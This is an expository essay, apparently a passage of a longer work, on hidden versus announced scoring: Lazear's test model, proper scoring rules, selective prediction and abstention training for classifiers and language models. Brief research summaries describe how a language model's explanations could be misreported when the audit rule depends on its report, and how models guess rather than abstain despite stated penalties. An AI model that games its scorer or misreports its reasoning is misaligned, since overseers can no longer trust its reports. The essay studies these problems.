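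A scorer can cancel the effect of q by raising the stakes. With two hidden questions out of ten, multiplying each counted loss by five makes research worth 0.16 again, and the forecaster researches all ten. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this method to get honest probabilities from AI agents. After the agents report, a platform checks each outcome with some positive probability and divides the Brier score by that probability. This method also raises the largest possible loss on a question, from 1 to 5 in the ten-question example. The choice between announcing and hiding the questions therefore matters most when the stakes have a limit. A grade, for example, cannot exceed 100%, and few forecasters would accept unlimited fines.

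### Lazear's model

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear works out the general case with fixed stakes and compares examiners to police who can each watch one mile of road. If drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine is the same on every mile, and when police are few it may be too low to stop anyone speeding. Announcing the locations at least stops speeding on the miles the police watch.

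For a test, let K be the penalty for not knowing an item that comes up, and q the share of all items that appear on the test. Let F(x) be the share of items that take less than x units of effort to learn. A pupil learns an item if the effort required is less than the penalty they expect for not knowing it.

- If the examiner announces the items, the expected penalty is K on a share q of them and zero on the rest. The pupil learns a share qF(K) of the whole syllabus.
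- If the examiner hides them, the expected penalty is qK on every item. The pupil learns a share F(qK).

Whether hiding or announcing the questions works better depends on how the effort needed to learn each item is distributed between 0 and K. If easy items are more common than hard ones, F rises steeply at first and then flattens, so F(qK) is greater than qF(K) and hiding works better. If hard items are more common, F rises slowly at first and then steepens, and announcing works better.

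An earlier version of the paper, Lazear (2004), *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, has an example with 100 items, ten test questions, a penalty of 0.5 and learning costs between 0 and 1. The formulas give these results for three distributions of costs:

| Learning costs | F(x) | Items learned if announced | Items learned if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | x² | 2.5 | 0.25 |
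| Evenly spread | x | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly low | 2x − x² | 7.5 | 9.75 |

When the effort needed to learn an item is uniformly distributed, pupils learn the same number of items under both policies, but hidden scoring takes less effort. Under hidden scoring, they learn the easiest items on the whole syllabus, at an average effort of 0.025 per item. After an announcement, they learn the announced items that take less than 0.5, at an average of 0.25. Lazear subtracts the effort of learning from its value, so hidden scoring does better by his measure in this case.

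The examiner can also reveal part of the information by naming a list of items and drawing the test from it at random. In the ten-question example with two scored questions, suppose the scorer names six. Each then counts with probability 1/3, which makes research worth 0.053, and the forecaster researches all six, compared with two after a full announcement and none under complete secrecy.

In general, if the list covers a share e of the items, the pupil learns a share eF(qK/e). Writing x for the expected penalty qK/e turns this into

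qK × F(x)/x.

The examiner has a fixed total penalty, qK, to spread over the syllabus, and pupils learn most when x maximises F(x)/x. If most items take a moderate amount of effort to learn, the best list is often longer than the test but shorter than the syllabus. Similar reasoning applies to police crackdowns. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that short bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of a police force's best strategy, and found support for this in Belgian traffic data.

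### Weak and strong pupils

Lazear concludes that examiners should tell weak pupils what the test will contain and be vaguer with strong ones. If the questions aren't announced, a pupil who finds learning hard won't study anything to avoid a small chance of a penalty, whereas a pupil who learns easily will study everything. The same reasoning applies to young children and to hard material. Primary schools tell children which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may hear only the general subject area. If a teacher wants the class to learn the hardest part of a course, Lazear advises telling them it is likely to come up. His evidence here is mostly that schools already do this, which doesn't show that pupils learn more as a result.

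When strong and weak pupils take the same test, hiding which topics will be scored can lead one group to learn more and the other less. Suppose the test scores four of ten topics, and pupils lose 0.16 for each scored topic they haven't learned. On the same scale, the effort of learning a topic is 0.05 for strong pupils and 0.12 for weak pupils. If the teacher hides the scored topics, the expected penalty for skipping a topic is 0.064, so strong pupils learn all ten and weak pupils learn none. If the teacher announces them, everyone learns those four. In a class with equal numbers of strong and weak pupils, hiding the topics gives a higher average, five instead of four, even though weak pupils learn nothing. If the teacher instead lists five topics that include the four, the expected penalty for skipping a listed topic is 0.128, so everyone learns all five.

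Motivation matters as well as ability. Lazear finds that a less predictable test works better for teachers who would cover much of the syllabus without an incentive, because even a small expected penalty makes them cover most of the rest.

Whether to announce the questions also depends on what the scorer wants. A tax office with few auditors deters more cheating by announcing which deductions it will check. But it collects more money by keeping its choice secret, because people then cheat on every deduction and the fines exceed the tax they would have paid on the announced ones.

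The argument so far treats the penalty K as fixed. If a school could set K freely, Lazear would have it make every item eligible and raise K until the expected penalty, qK, equalled the value of learning an item.

### When questions share knowledge

Lazear assumes that learning one item doesn't make another easier or harder to learn. He admits that this is unrealistic, since algebra makes calculus easier and people can only memorise so much in one sitting. Changing the assumption can reverse the result.

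Suppose the ten questions come in five pairs, and that research on either question in a pair improves both forecasts. If two questions are scored and the forecaster doesn't know which, researching a pair is now worth 2 × 0.032 = 0.064, which outweighs the effort it takes. The forecaster therefore researches every pair and improves all ten forecasts, whereas hiding the scored questions previously improved none. Announcing two questions from different pairs improves only four forecasts.

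A learner may also be able to choose between broad and narrow study. Suppose that a general course takes effort of 0.20 and improves all ten forecasts as much as separate research would. With two scored questions, the course is worth 0.32 whether or not the scorer announces them, because two questions count either way. Under hidden scoring, the forecaster takes the course. After an announcement, the forecaster can get the same benefit by researching the two questions separately, which takes effort of only 0.10, so they skip the course and the other eight forecasts stay at 0.5. If the course took effort of 0.08, the forecaster would take it in both cases and the announcement would do no harm. So when general study is worth the effort, an announcement harms performance on the unscored questions only if it lets the learner do well on the scored ones through narrower study that takes less effort.

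When a forecaster has time to research only five of the ten questions and four count, hiding which four leads the forecaster to research five questions instead of just the scored four. On average, only two of those five count. Hiding the scored questions therefore lowers expected loss over all ten from 1.86 to 1.70 but raises it on the scored four from 0.36 to 0.68. A scorer who cares mainly about those four should announce them.

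### Work that no test can measure

Keeping the scored questions secret can only protect effort on topics that might be scored. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when part of a job cannot be measured at all. Their main example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test results. The test covers basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and time spent teaching basic skills leaves less time for encouraging the other two.

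If we ignore risk, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured work is

reward = v₁ − d·v₂,

where v₁ is the value of a unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If v₁ is 3, v₂ is 4 and d is 0.5, the reward should be 1. At d = 0.75 it should be zero, and above that the teacher should lose pay for better test results. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative, and the reward should be higher than 3. When the teacher dislikes risk and the test is a noisy measure, the best reward is closer to zero.

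Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same idea to explain why people often pay builders a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. They assume a builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and is happy to divide it as the owner asks. A bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention away from care and courtesy, which are hard to measure. If the job is worthless without care, the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Another remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other tasks to someone else.

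Lazear argues that most complaints about school tests concern topics that examiners could test but don't, such as irregular polygons when the test always asks about regular ones. An examiner can get pupils to revise irregular polygons again by including them among the topics that might be tested. This won't protect pupils' curiosity, and may leave less time for it if they revise more as a result.

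### Keeping the weights secret

In Lazear's model each item takes its own effort to learn, so a pupil can decide about each one separately. When tasks compete for the same effort, hidden scoring may not spread that effort. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider a worker who finds one of two tasks somewhat easier. The employer wants effort on both but doesn't know which one is easier for the worker.

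If the employer knew which task a worker found harder, it could pay more for that task, just enough to make the worker willing to do both. If it didn't know, letting workers choose between two contracts, each paying more for a different task, would not help, because workers would pick the one that pays more for the task they already find easy and neglect the other. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of contracts with announced, fixed rates of pay per task can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

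The alternative is to toss a coin after the work is done. In the simplest version, only the task the coin selects earns anything, which amounts to hidden scoring of one question out of two. A worker who doesn't mind risk still puts all their effort into the easier task, since it has the same chance of counting and costs less. A worker who dislikes risk worries that the coin will pick the neglected task, and balances their effort as insurance. When both tasks get some effort, the gap between them is

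ln λ / (rβ),

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r is the worker's aversion to risk and β is the rate of pay. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a worker with r = 1 puts 0.31 into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With r = 4 the split is 0.23 and 0.19, and below about r = 0.4 the harder task gets nothing.

Secret rates expose the worker to extra risk, which the employer has to pay for. Ederer and colleagues find that announced rates are better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance. Secret rates are better if, for example, the two tasks are nearly equally hard for the worker, or if the worker is very risk-averse and the measurements are accurate. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted to hide the content of civil service exams to make "aptitude of equal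 necessity in relation to every part".

Their case for secrecy applies to simple pay schemes, in which each unit of measured output earns a fixed rate once the coin has landed. They note that if the employer could write contracts of any complexity, some announced contract would create the same incentives at lower cost, but it would be hard to describe and for workers to understand.

### Scoring rules that buy effort

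In the ten-question example, hiding two questions failed partly because the Brier score rewards research only weakly. A different proper rule with the same range can reward it more strongly. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) developed a framework for finding the rules that reward effort most within fixed limits, and found that standard rules are far from optimal.

If the scorer knows the forecaster's starting belief, the best rule is simple. For a starting belief of 0.5, it gives a score of 1 if the event goes the way the forecast leans, 0 if it goes the other way, and 0.5 for a forecast of exactly 0.5. Research that moves the forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. This gain of 0.4 is two and a half times the gain under the Brier score, although both rules range from 0 to 1. When two of ten questions are scored and the forecaster doesn't know which, researching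 a question now adds 0.08 to the expected score, so the forecaster researches all ten.

The drawback is that a forecast of 0.6 gets the same score as one of 0.9, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Mixing in a little of the Brier score makes it strictly proper. With two hidden questions, a mix of 95% the new rule and 5% Brier still makes research worth about 0.078.

With several questions, the scorer can also choose how to combine the results. Suppose that research reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question for certain, that guesses are right half the time, that the grade lies between 0 and 1, and that effort is measured in the same units as the grade. If the grade is the average over ten questions, researching a question is worthwhile only if it takes no more than 0.05 of effort. If pupils get 1 when all ten answers are right and 0 otherwise, researching every question is worthwhile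 even when each takes almost 0.1. Requiring every marked answer to be right also helps when scoring is hidden. If the teacher marks two questions at random, averaging them makes research worthwhile at up to 0.05 of effort per question, while requiring both to be right raises that limit to 0.075. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* points out that checking one piece of work at random and grading it on its own amounts to averaging separate scores, which is very far from the best way to reward effort.

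Effort doesn't always succeed, and an all-or-nothing grade punishes pupils who tried. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) lets pupils leave an answer blank. Suppose the effort of studying a question is equivalent to losing a share c of the grade, and reveals the answer with probability p. The scoring rule that makes the question worth studying while using the least of the grade gives c/p for a blank, 2c/p for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A guess then earns the same on average as a blank, and studying raises the expected score by c, which just offsets the effort. With c = 0.05, a right answer must be worth 0.2 of the grade if p = 0.5, and the whole grade if p = 0.1.

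Hartline and colleagues then ask which tasks a teacher should assign, given how valuable each is, how much it costs and how likely effort is to succeed. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases quickly. They show that one of two simple schemes always comes within a constant factor of it:

- The teacher adds up separate scores for each task, shifts the total and cuts it off at the limits of the grade. This works well when effort usually succeeds at low cost, because the total is then predictable and rarely reaches the limits.
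- The teacher gives the full grade for enough right answers and no wrong ones. This suits tasks where effort often fails.

The factor in their proof is 1,091, which is far too large to reassure a teacher in practice, but the proof shows that the shortfall cannot grow without limit as tasks are added.

More recent work changes what the scorer knows and what the forecaster can choose. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes several of these extensions. Chen and Yu (2026) consider a scorer who knows only a range of possibilities for what research might reveal. Wu (2026) lets the forecaster choose how precise to be about a quantity, and finds that the best rule pays the whole budget if the forecast is close enough and nothing otherwise. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) arrives at a similar cut-off prize for investment professionals. Contests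 also pay prizes above a cut-off, but their cut-off depends on what rivals do.

Liu and Saona study forecasters who dislike risk, for whom even the Brier score can stop being proper. In their example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers. A scorer who knows how much the analyst dislikes risk can adjust the payments to make honesty the best choice again. Liu and Saona show how, and find that the rule that pays most for research still depends only on which side of the starting belief the forecast falls.

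Risk aversion complicates the remedy of raising the stakes for hidden questions. In Liu and Saona's model, multiplying all payments by five has the same effect on reports as making the forecaster five times as averse to risk. A scorer who checks one question in five and pays five times as much must therefore redesign the rule for the larger gamble. If the scorer doesn't know the forecaster's attitude to risk, fixed payments can generally reveal only whether the forecaster thinks an event is more likely than not. Paying in chances to win a fixed prize can reveal the forecaster's exact probability, because the forecaster then wants only the best chance of winning.

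### Forecasts that decide which question counts

Random scoring keeps forecasts honest only if the forecasts don't affect which ones are scored. Suppose a scorer checks only forecasts above 0.5 and assigns no loss to the others. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, and can avoid it by reporting 0.5.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem for AI explanations. A language model reports how strongly each factor influenced its answer, and a checker changes some of the factors to see whether the answer changes. A Brier-type score makes honest reports the best choice if the probability of checking each factor is fixed in advance. If that probability depends on the report, a proper score no longer guarantees that honest reports are the best choice.

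The same difficulty arises whenever people use forecasts to make decisions, since nobody finds out what would have happened under the options they rejected. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will invest in whichever option looks better after the expert's forecast, and will pay the expert for improving the forecast for that option.

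If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't changed the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore expects to earn more by lying, which leads the company to the worse investment.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a market where experts revise a forecast in turn, the company can rule out such lies only if it gives every option some chance of being chosen. If an option had no chance, two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report, so no rule could make honesty the single best choice for both. If every option has a chance, the company can make honesty the best choice by dividing the expert's score by the probability that the selected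 option had of being chosen.

Suppose the company picks the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. On average, the divided scores add up to what the expert would earn if the company could observe both investments. An honest expert then expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22. Lying about wind lowers this by 0.32, to an expected loss of about 0.10.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on them. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score by that chance, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

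Randomising means the company must sometimes choose an option it expects to do worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to remove this inefficiency. In the energy example, choosing solar one time in ten lowers the chance of a profit from 40% to 39.3%. The company could reduce this loss by choosing solar less often, but the payments would grow. When the company picks solar, the expert gains or loses about 6.7 on the solar forecast if solar is chosen one time in ten, and about 67 if it is chosen one time in a hundred.

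Uncertainty from another source can sometimes replace the company's random choice. In the lending model of *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report without seeing one another's reports, so none of them can tell which decision the combined reports will produce. Under certain conditions, the lender can therefore follow a fixed rule and still get honest answers.

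A company that only wants to know what to do can also ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable payment rule makes it best for the expert to name the option the company would prefer, without the company having to choose at random. This holds for a broad class of goals, including maximising expected value. The company then learns which investment to make, but not how likely either one is to succeed.

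## Learners that choose what they are scored on

Some scorers let the learner choose which predictions are scored, whereas the company in the previous section had to guard against its energy expert influencing that choice. Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for two different problems of this kind. In one, a forecaster watches a sequence and decides when to make a single forecast and how long a stretch it covers. In the other, a model receives separate questions and may decline some of them.

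### Choosing when to predict

Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, imagines a frog that needs one minute to cross a road. It can't see cars coming, but it can wait as long as it likes and remember when earlier cars passed. If it knows that at most one car will ever come, it can pick one of the first 100 minutes at random and have at least a 99% chance of surviving. If it always crossed in the fifth minute, the car might come then, and if it waited for the car to pass, it might wait forever. Drucker proved that under the much weaker assumption that cars pass in 10% of minutes in the long run, the frog can bring its chance of crossing safely as close to 90% as it likes, whatever pattern the cars follow.

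Drucker also considered a forecaster that can assume nothing about the sequence it is predicting. An opponent fixes a sequence of 0s and 1s in advance and reveals it one bit at a time. The forecaster must predict once what fraction of the next N bits will be 1s, but it chooses N and when to predict. The opponent may know the forecaster's strategy but not its random choices. Drucker proved that if the sequence is long enough, the forecaster can be as accurate as it likes, with a probability as close to 1 as it likes.

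The strategy picks a length at random from 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the whole sequence, and then picks a random block of that length. It watches the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will contain the same fraction of 1s. These are its squared errors on three sequences of eight bits:

| Sequence | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
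| 01010101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 00110011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 00001111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Each sequence is unpredictable at one of three scales and perfectly predictable at the other two. The opponent can choose which scale to make unpredictable, but a forecaster who chooses a scale at random picks that one only a third of the time.

Qiao and Valiant (2019) show in *A Theory of Selective Prediction* that the strategy's expected squared error is at most 1/k on any sequence of 2ᵏ numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose we take the average of the whole sequence, then of a random half, then of a random half of that, and so on until one number remains. The expected squares of the k changes in the average add up to the variance of the numbers, which is at most 1/4. Each change is half the difference between the two halves' averages, while the forecast error is the full difference, so the squared error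 is four times the squared change. The expected squared errors at the k scales therefore add up to at most 1, and a scale picked at random has an expected squared error of at most 1/k.

This error shrinks very slowly because k is the logarithm of the length. For a million numbers, k is about 20 and the bound is 0.05, which allows a typical error of 0.22. Halving the bound takes about a trillion numbers. Drucker's version of the strategy uses a sequence of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ bits to come within 0.1 of the truth with 90% probability.

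Drucker asked whether some other strategy could manage with far fewer, and Qiao and Valiant proved that none can. They build a random sequence by setting the average of the whole to 1/2, then moving the average of each half randomly up or down from that, the average of each quarter from that of its half, and so on down to single numbers. They choose the sizes of the moves so that every scale contributes the same amount of variance. Whatever window the forecaster picks, and however much it has already seen, the average over that window has a variance of at least 1/(64k). No strategy can have a smaller expected squared error, so the simple strategy is optimal up to a constant factor.

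The guarantee depends on the forecaster being free to choose both when to forecast and how far ahead. If the opponent knows when the forecast will come, it can toss a coin and set every later bit to the result, which makes the expected squared error at least 1/4. Qiao and Valiant show that if the forecaster always uses the same window length, or must always forecast everything that remains, some sequence keeps the error at 1/64 or more, however long the sequence is. In the previous section the scorer gained by hiding which questions would count, but here the learner has to hide them from whoever produces the data. The guarantee also assumes that the data don't react to the forecast, which would be false if a large investor announced a prediction about the stock market.

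A forecast is sometimes useful only at certain times, as when people mostly care about the weather if they plan to go out. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, gave the forecaster a fixed list of permitted starting times. With m evenly spaced starting times, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/log m. But if each gap between starting times is twice as long as the one before, the worst-case error stays above a fixed positive number, however many starting times there are. This is because at least a quarter of any window falls within a single gap, and the opponent can set every outcome in that gap to the result of one coin toss.

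### What the chosen window leaves out

A forecaster can do well in this game while knowing almost nothing about the sequence. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the forecast for a window of half a million bits will be very close to the truth, but the forecaster can't predict any single toss better than chance.

Success at one scale doesn't carry over to another. On the sequence 00001111, a forecaster who happened to choose blocks of two would be exactly right. If it concluded from this that the recent past is a good guide and used the first four bits to predict the last four, it would be as wrong as possible. The guarantee is an average over the forecaster's random choices and doesn't cover any window the forecaster didn't choose.

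Qiao and Valiant found a similar gap between predicting how well something can be learned and learning it. A forecaster with a collection of models can use the same strategy to predict how well the best of them will fit the coming data, with an expected squared error of at most 4/k, however large or complex the collection is. Picking that model is harder. In one of their examples, with k models and losses between 0 and 1, a forecaster who chooses the model that best fitted the first half of the block does worse on the second half than the best model for that half, by at least 1/8 on average, no matter how long the sequence is.

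### Declining questions

The other kind of selective prediction goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that read printed characters and could reject uncertain ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. If the machine's answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. Chow's rule is therefore to answer if p is at least 1 − c and otherwise abstain.

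Coverage is the share of questions that the machine answers. Suppose a classifier receives five equally common kinds of question. Its chances of being right on them are 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and it can calculate these chances exactly.

| Cost of abstaining | Lowest chance at which it answers | Coverage | Errors among its answers | Errors on declined questions, if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
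| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 15.2% | – |
| 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 60% | 5.3% | 30.0% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 40% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

As the penalty for abstaining falls, the classifier gets a smaller share of its answers wrong but answers fewer questions. It is no better at the task, because it applies Chow's rule to answers it has already worked out. If forced to answer the hardest kind of question, it would still be right 60% of the time. Choosing which questions are scored can harm performance on the rest only if the learner knows during training that it will be able to decline, and this knowledge shapes what it learns.

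### Training for the questions a network will keep

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue that a learner should use its knowledge of which questions will be scored. They describe an exam with ten questions, one on each topic of a course, where students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. They don't say who gets the higher grade, but clearly expect it to be Alice.

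SelectiveNet is a network with one output that answers the question and another that decides whether to give the answer. The developer sets a target coverage, which is the share of examples the network should answer. Training minimises the error on the examples it does answer, with a penalty if it answers fewer than the target. A third output, the auxiliary head, answers the same questions as the first but is scored on every training example. It shares the network's main layers and counts for half of the total loss. The developer discards it after training.

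Geifman and El-Yaniv call this head essential. Without it, they argue, the network would focus on a fraction of the training examples before learning accurate basic features, and would overfit to the wrong examples. Half of the network's loss therefore covers every training example, just as Bob's studying covers every question. They did not report a run without the head, so its effect is not measured in their paper.

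The SelectiveNet paper compares SelectiveNet with an ordinary network that abstains when its highest class score is below a threshold. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column is for SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage, with its threshold lowered so that it answers more.

| Coverage | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet trained for this coverage | SelectiveNet trained for 70% |
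|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.88% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.65% |

SelectiveNet's gains are consistent but small in absolute terms. At 70% coverage, where each network answers about 7,000 of the 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet makes about 22 errors and the ordinary network about 29. The difference is larger on pictures of cats and dogs, where the error rates at 80% coverage are 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.68% for the ordinary network. On house numbers, the two perform equally well at 95% coverage.

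The last column best shows what a network loses by specialising. At 90% coverage, the network trained for 70% did worse than one trained for 90%, but it still beat the ordinary network. Training for the easier images did no visible harm on the next 20%. Geifman and El-Yaniv don't report how it did on the last 10%, but they plotted how the network represents the images it rejects. In the ordinary network, even the images below the threshold formed fairly separate clusters by category. In SelectiveNet, rejected aeroplanes, ships and birds overlapped. They suggest that SelectiveNet wasn't wasting capacity on telling these images apart, as we would expect if it had specialised. The plot can't show how many of them it would get wrong.

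In 2022 Leo Feng and other researchers found that SelectiveNet and similar methods did better because their training produced a better classifier, not because they had learned what to decline. When the researchers ignored the separate selection output and used the classifier's own scores to decide when to abstain, results improved at every coverage on every data set they tried, without extra computation. This fits the last column of the table, where a network trained for 70% coverage kept its lead at 90%. In the exam example, Alice's way of studying taught her more about the subject, but she was no better than Bob at picking questions.

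Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, ran the missing test on a related network that predicts a number with a range around it and may abstain. This network also has auxiliary outputs scored on every example. Removing them made the results worse on 14 of 18 data sets, by a median of 2.0%. The auxiliary outputs therefore help, but less than "essential" suggests.

They also made the network answer every question. Its typical error was then 4.4% higher, at the median, than that of a network trained to answer everything. To find out why, they retrained it with a coverage target of 100%, which keeps the extra outputs but removes any reason to specialise. The difference fell to 0.6%, so most of the increase in error came from training for a chosen subset, and it occurred even with the auxiliary outputs. The 4.4% is an average over all questions, including those the network had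 trained to answer, so the increase may be larger on the questions it had declined.

Rubi and Katz's results also suggest a limit to what Feng and the others found. Abstaining whenever their network's range is wide discards many ranges that were right, because a wide range is more likely to contain the true value. With the predictions held fixed, a learned selector did better than this rule on all 20 data sets in their study. A separate selector can help a lot here because the width of a range is a poor guide to whether it contains the true value. It has less to add to a classifier, whose highest score is usually a fair guide to its chance of being right.

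### Language models rewarded for abstaining

Developers often train language models on questions with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models after telling them they could abstain and that wrong answers carried a severe penalty. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Under that rule, these models would have scored better by abstaining on every question. Telling the models the scoring rule at test time did little to change behaviour they had learned under a different rule.

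The remedy is to let the model abstain during training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for abstaining and adjusts the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.7, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure, which is Chow's rule with a cost of 0.3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

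A model can give fewer wrong answers just by abstaining at random, so a drop in errors doesn't prove that it has learned what to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. A method that makes fewer errors at that coverage must either answer better or be better at declining the questions it would get wrong.

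Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then learns to decline 30, of which it would have got 25 wrong. If its other answers stay the same, 15 of the remaining 70 are wrong, an error rate of 21.4%. If training also corrects four more of those answers than it spoils, 11 are wrong, and the further drop to 15.7% comes from better answers rather than from declining questions.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On three models and three sets of factual questions, they compared it with the original model set to abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model had got 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. When the threshold used the probability the original model gave its own answer, the figure for the questions it declined was only 59%. It rose to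 85% with a better measure of confidence, which samples several answers and checks how much they differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about five percentage points. Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

A model may not need to know during training that it will be able to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models only to answer correctly, with every question scored. They then added a threshold for abstaining, using a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. Its lead over TruthRL was narrow, with 17 wins in 27 comparisons.

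Adding the threshold afterwards also makes coverage easier to control. A developer can change a threshold at any time, but TruthRL's coverage barely moved when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, however, reports that changing the reward gives direct control over the trade-off, so how well rewards control coverage may depend on the training method.

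### Declined questions and new kinds of question

Models that abstain seem to decline questions they would mostly get wrong. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer from documents that another model had found, or to reply "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. It was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right on 10.94% of them.

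This doesn't show that training to abstain made the model worse at the declined questions, since they may have been just as hard for it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest they were, because the original models already gave wrong answers to 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Measuring any damage would require forcing answers to the same declined questions before and after training. Rubi and Katz's 4.4% comes closest to this, but it concerns numerical predictions and covers all questions together.

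There is better evidence that abstention itself transfers poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on examples of refusing to answer struggle to do so on other subjects, and that further fine-tuning can erode the habit. *TIAR* (2026) trains models to abstain on unanswerable questions and reports results for six kinds. The share that a model declined ranged from about 46% for one kind to more than 95% for another. Some kinds are probably harder to recognise than others, so the spread doesn't measure transfer alone, but a high score on one kind doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

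A separate threshold also has to be updated when the model is retrained. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own signals of confidence. After training, they had to refit the classifier that judges the model's answers, and it was then nearly as good as before at identifying wrong answers.

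## Experiments that score all or part of a training sequence

A model that abstains chooses which of its answers count, but the developer chooses which tokens (words or pieces of words) count in a language model's training sequences. Only these tokens, the scored subset, contribute to the training loss, which is the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

Changing which tokens are scored can help a model in three ways. Scoring more tokens provides more training signal from the same text. Leaving out unpredictable or irrelevant tokens reduces noise in that signal. If the input reveals which positions are scored, the model can learn to prioritise predicting them. Experiments often change two of these factors at once, so better results alone rarely show which one caused the improvement.

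### Classifiers that also model their inputs

Long before large language models existed, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared a whole-sequence learner with an informed one. Both sort examples into two classes using n features. Naive Bayes models the features and the label together, so it has to account for everything in the data, while logistic regression models only the label, given the features. Both produce the same kind of rule, which adds up a weight for each feature and picks a class according to whether the total is above zero.

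With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best rule of this kind. Naive Bayes can converge to a worse one because it treats the features as independent within each class. Suppose an email filter checks for the words "wire" and "transfer", which always appear together and as a pair triple the odds of spam, and for a colleague's name, which divides the odds by five. If the odds start out even, an email containing all three has odds of 3 to 5, so it is probably genuine. Naive Bayes counts the evidence from the pair twice, gets odds of 9 to 5 and classifies the email as spam. Logistic regression can avoid this by splitting the weight between the two words.

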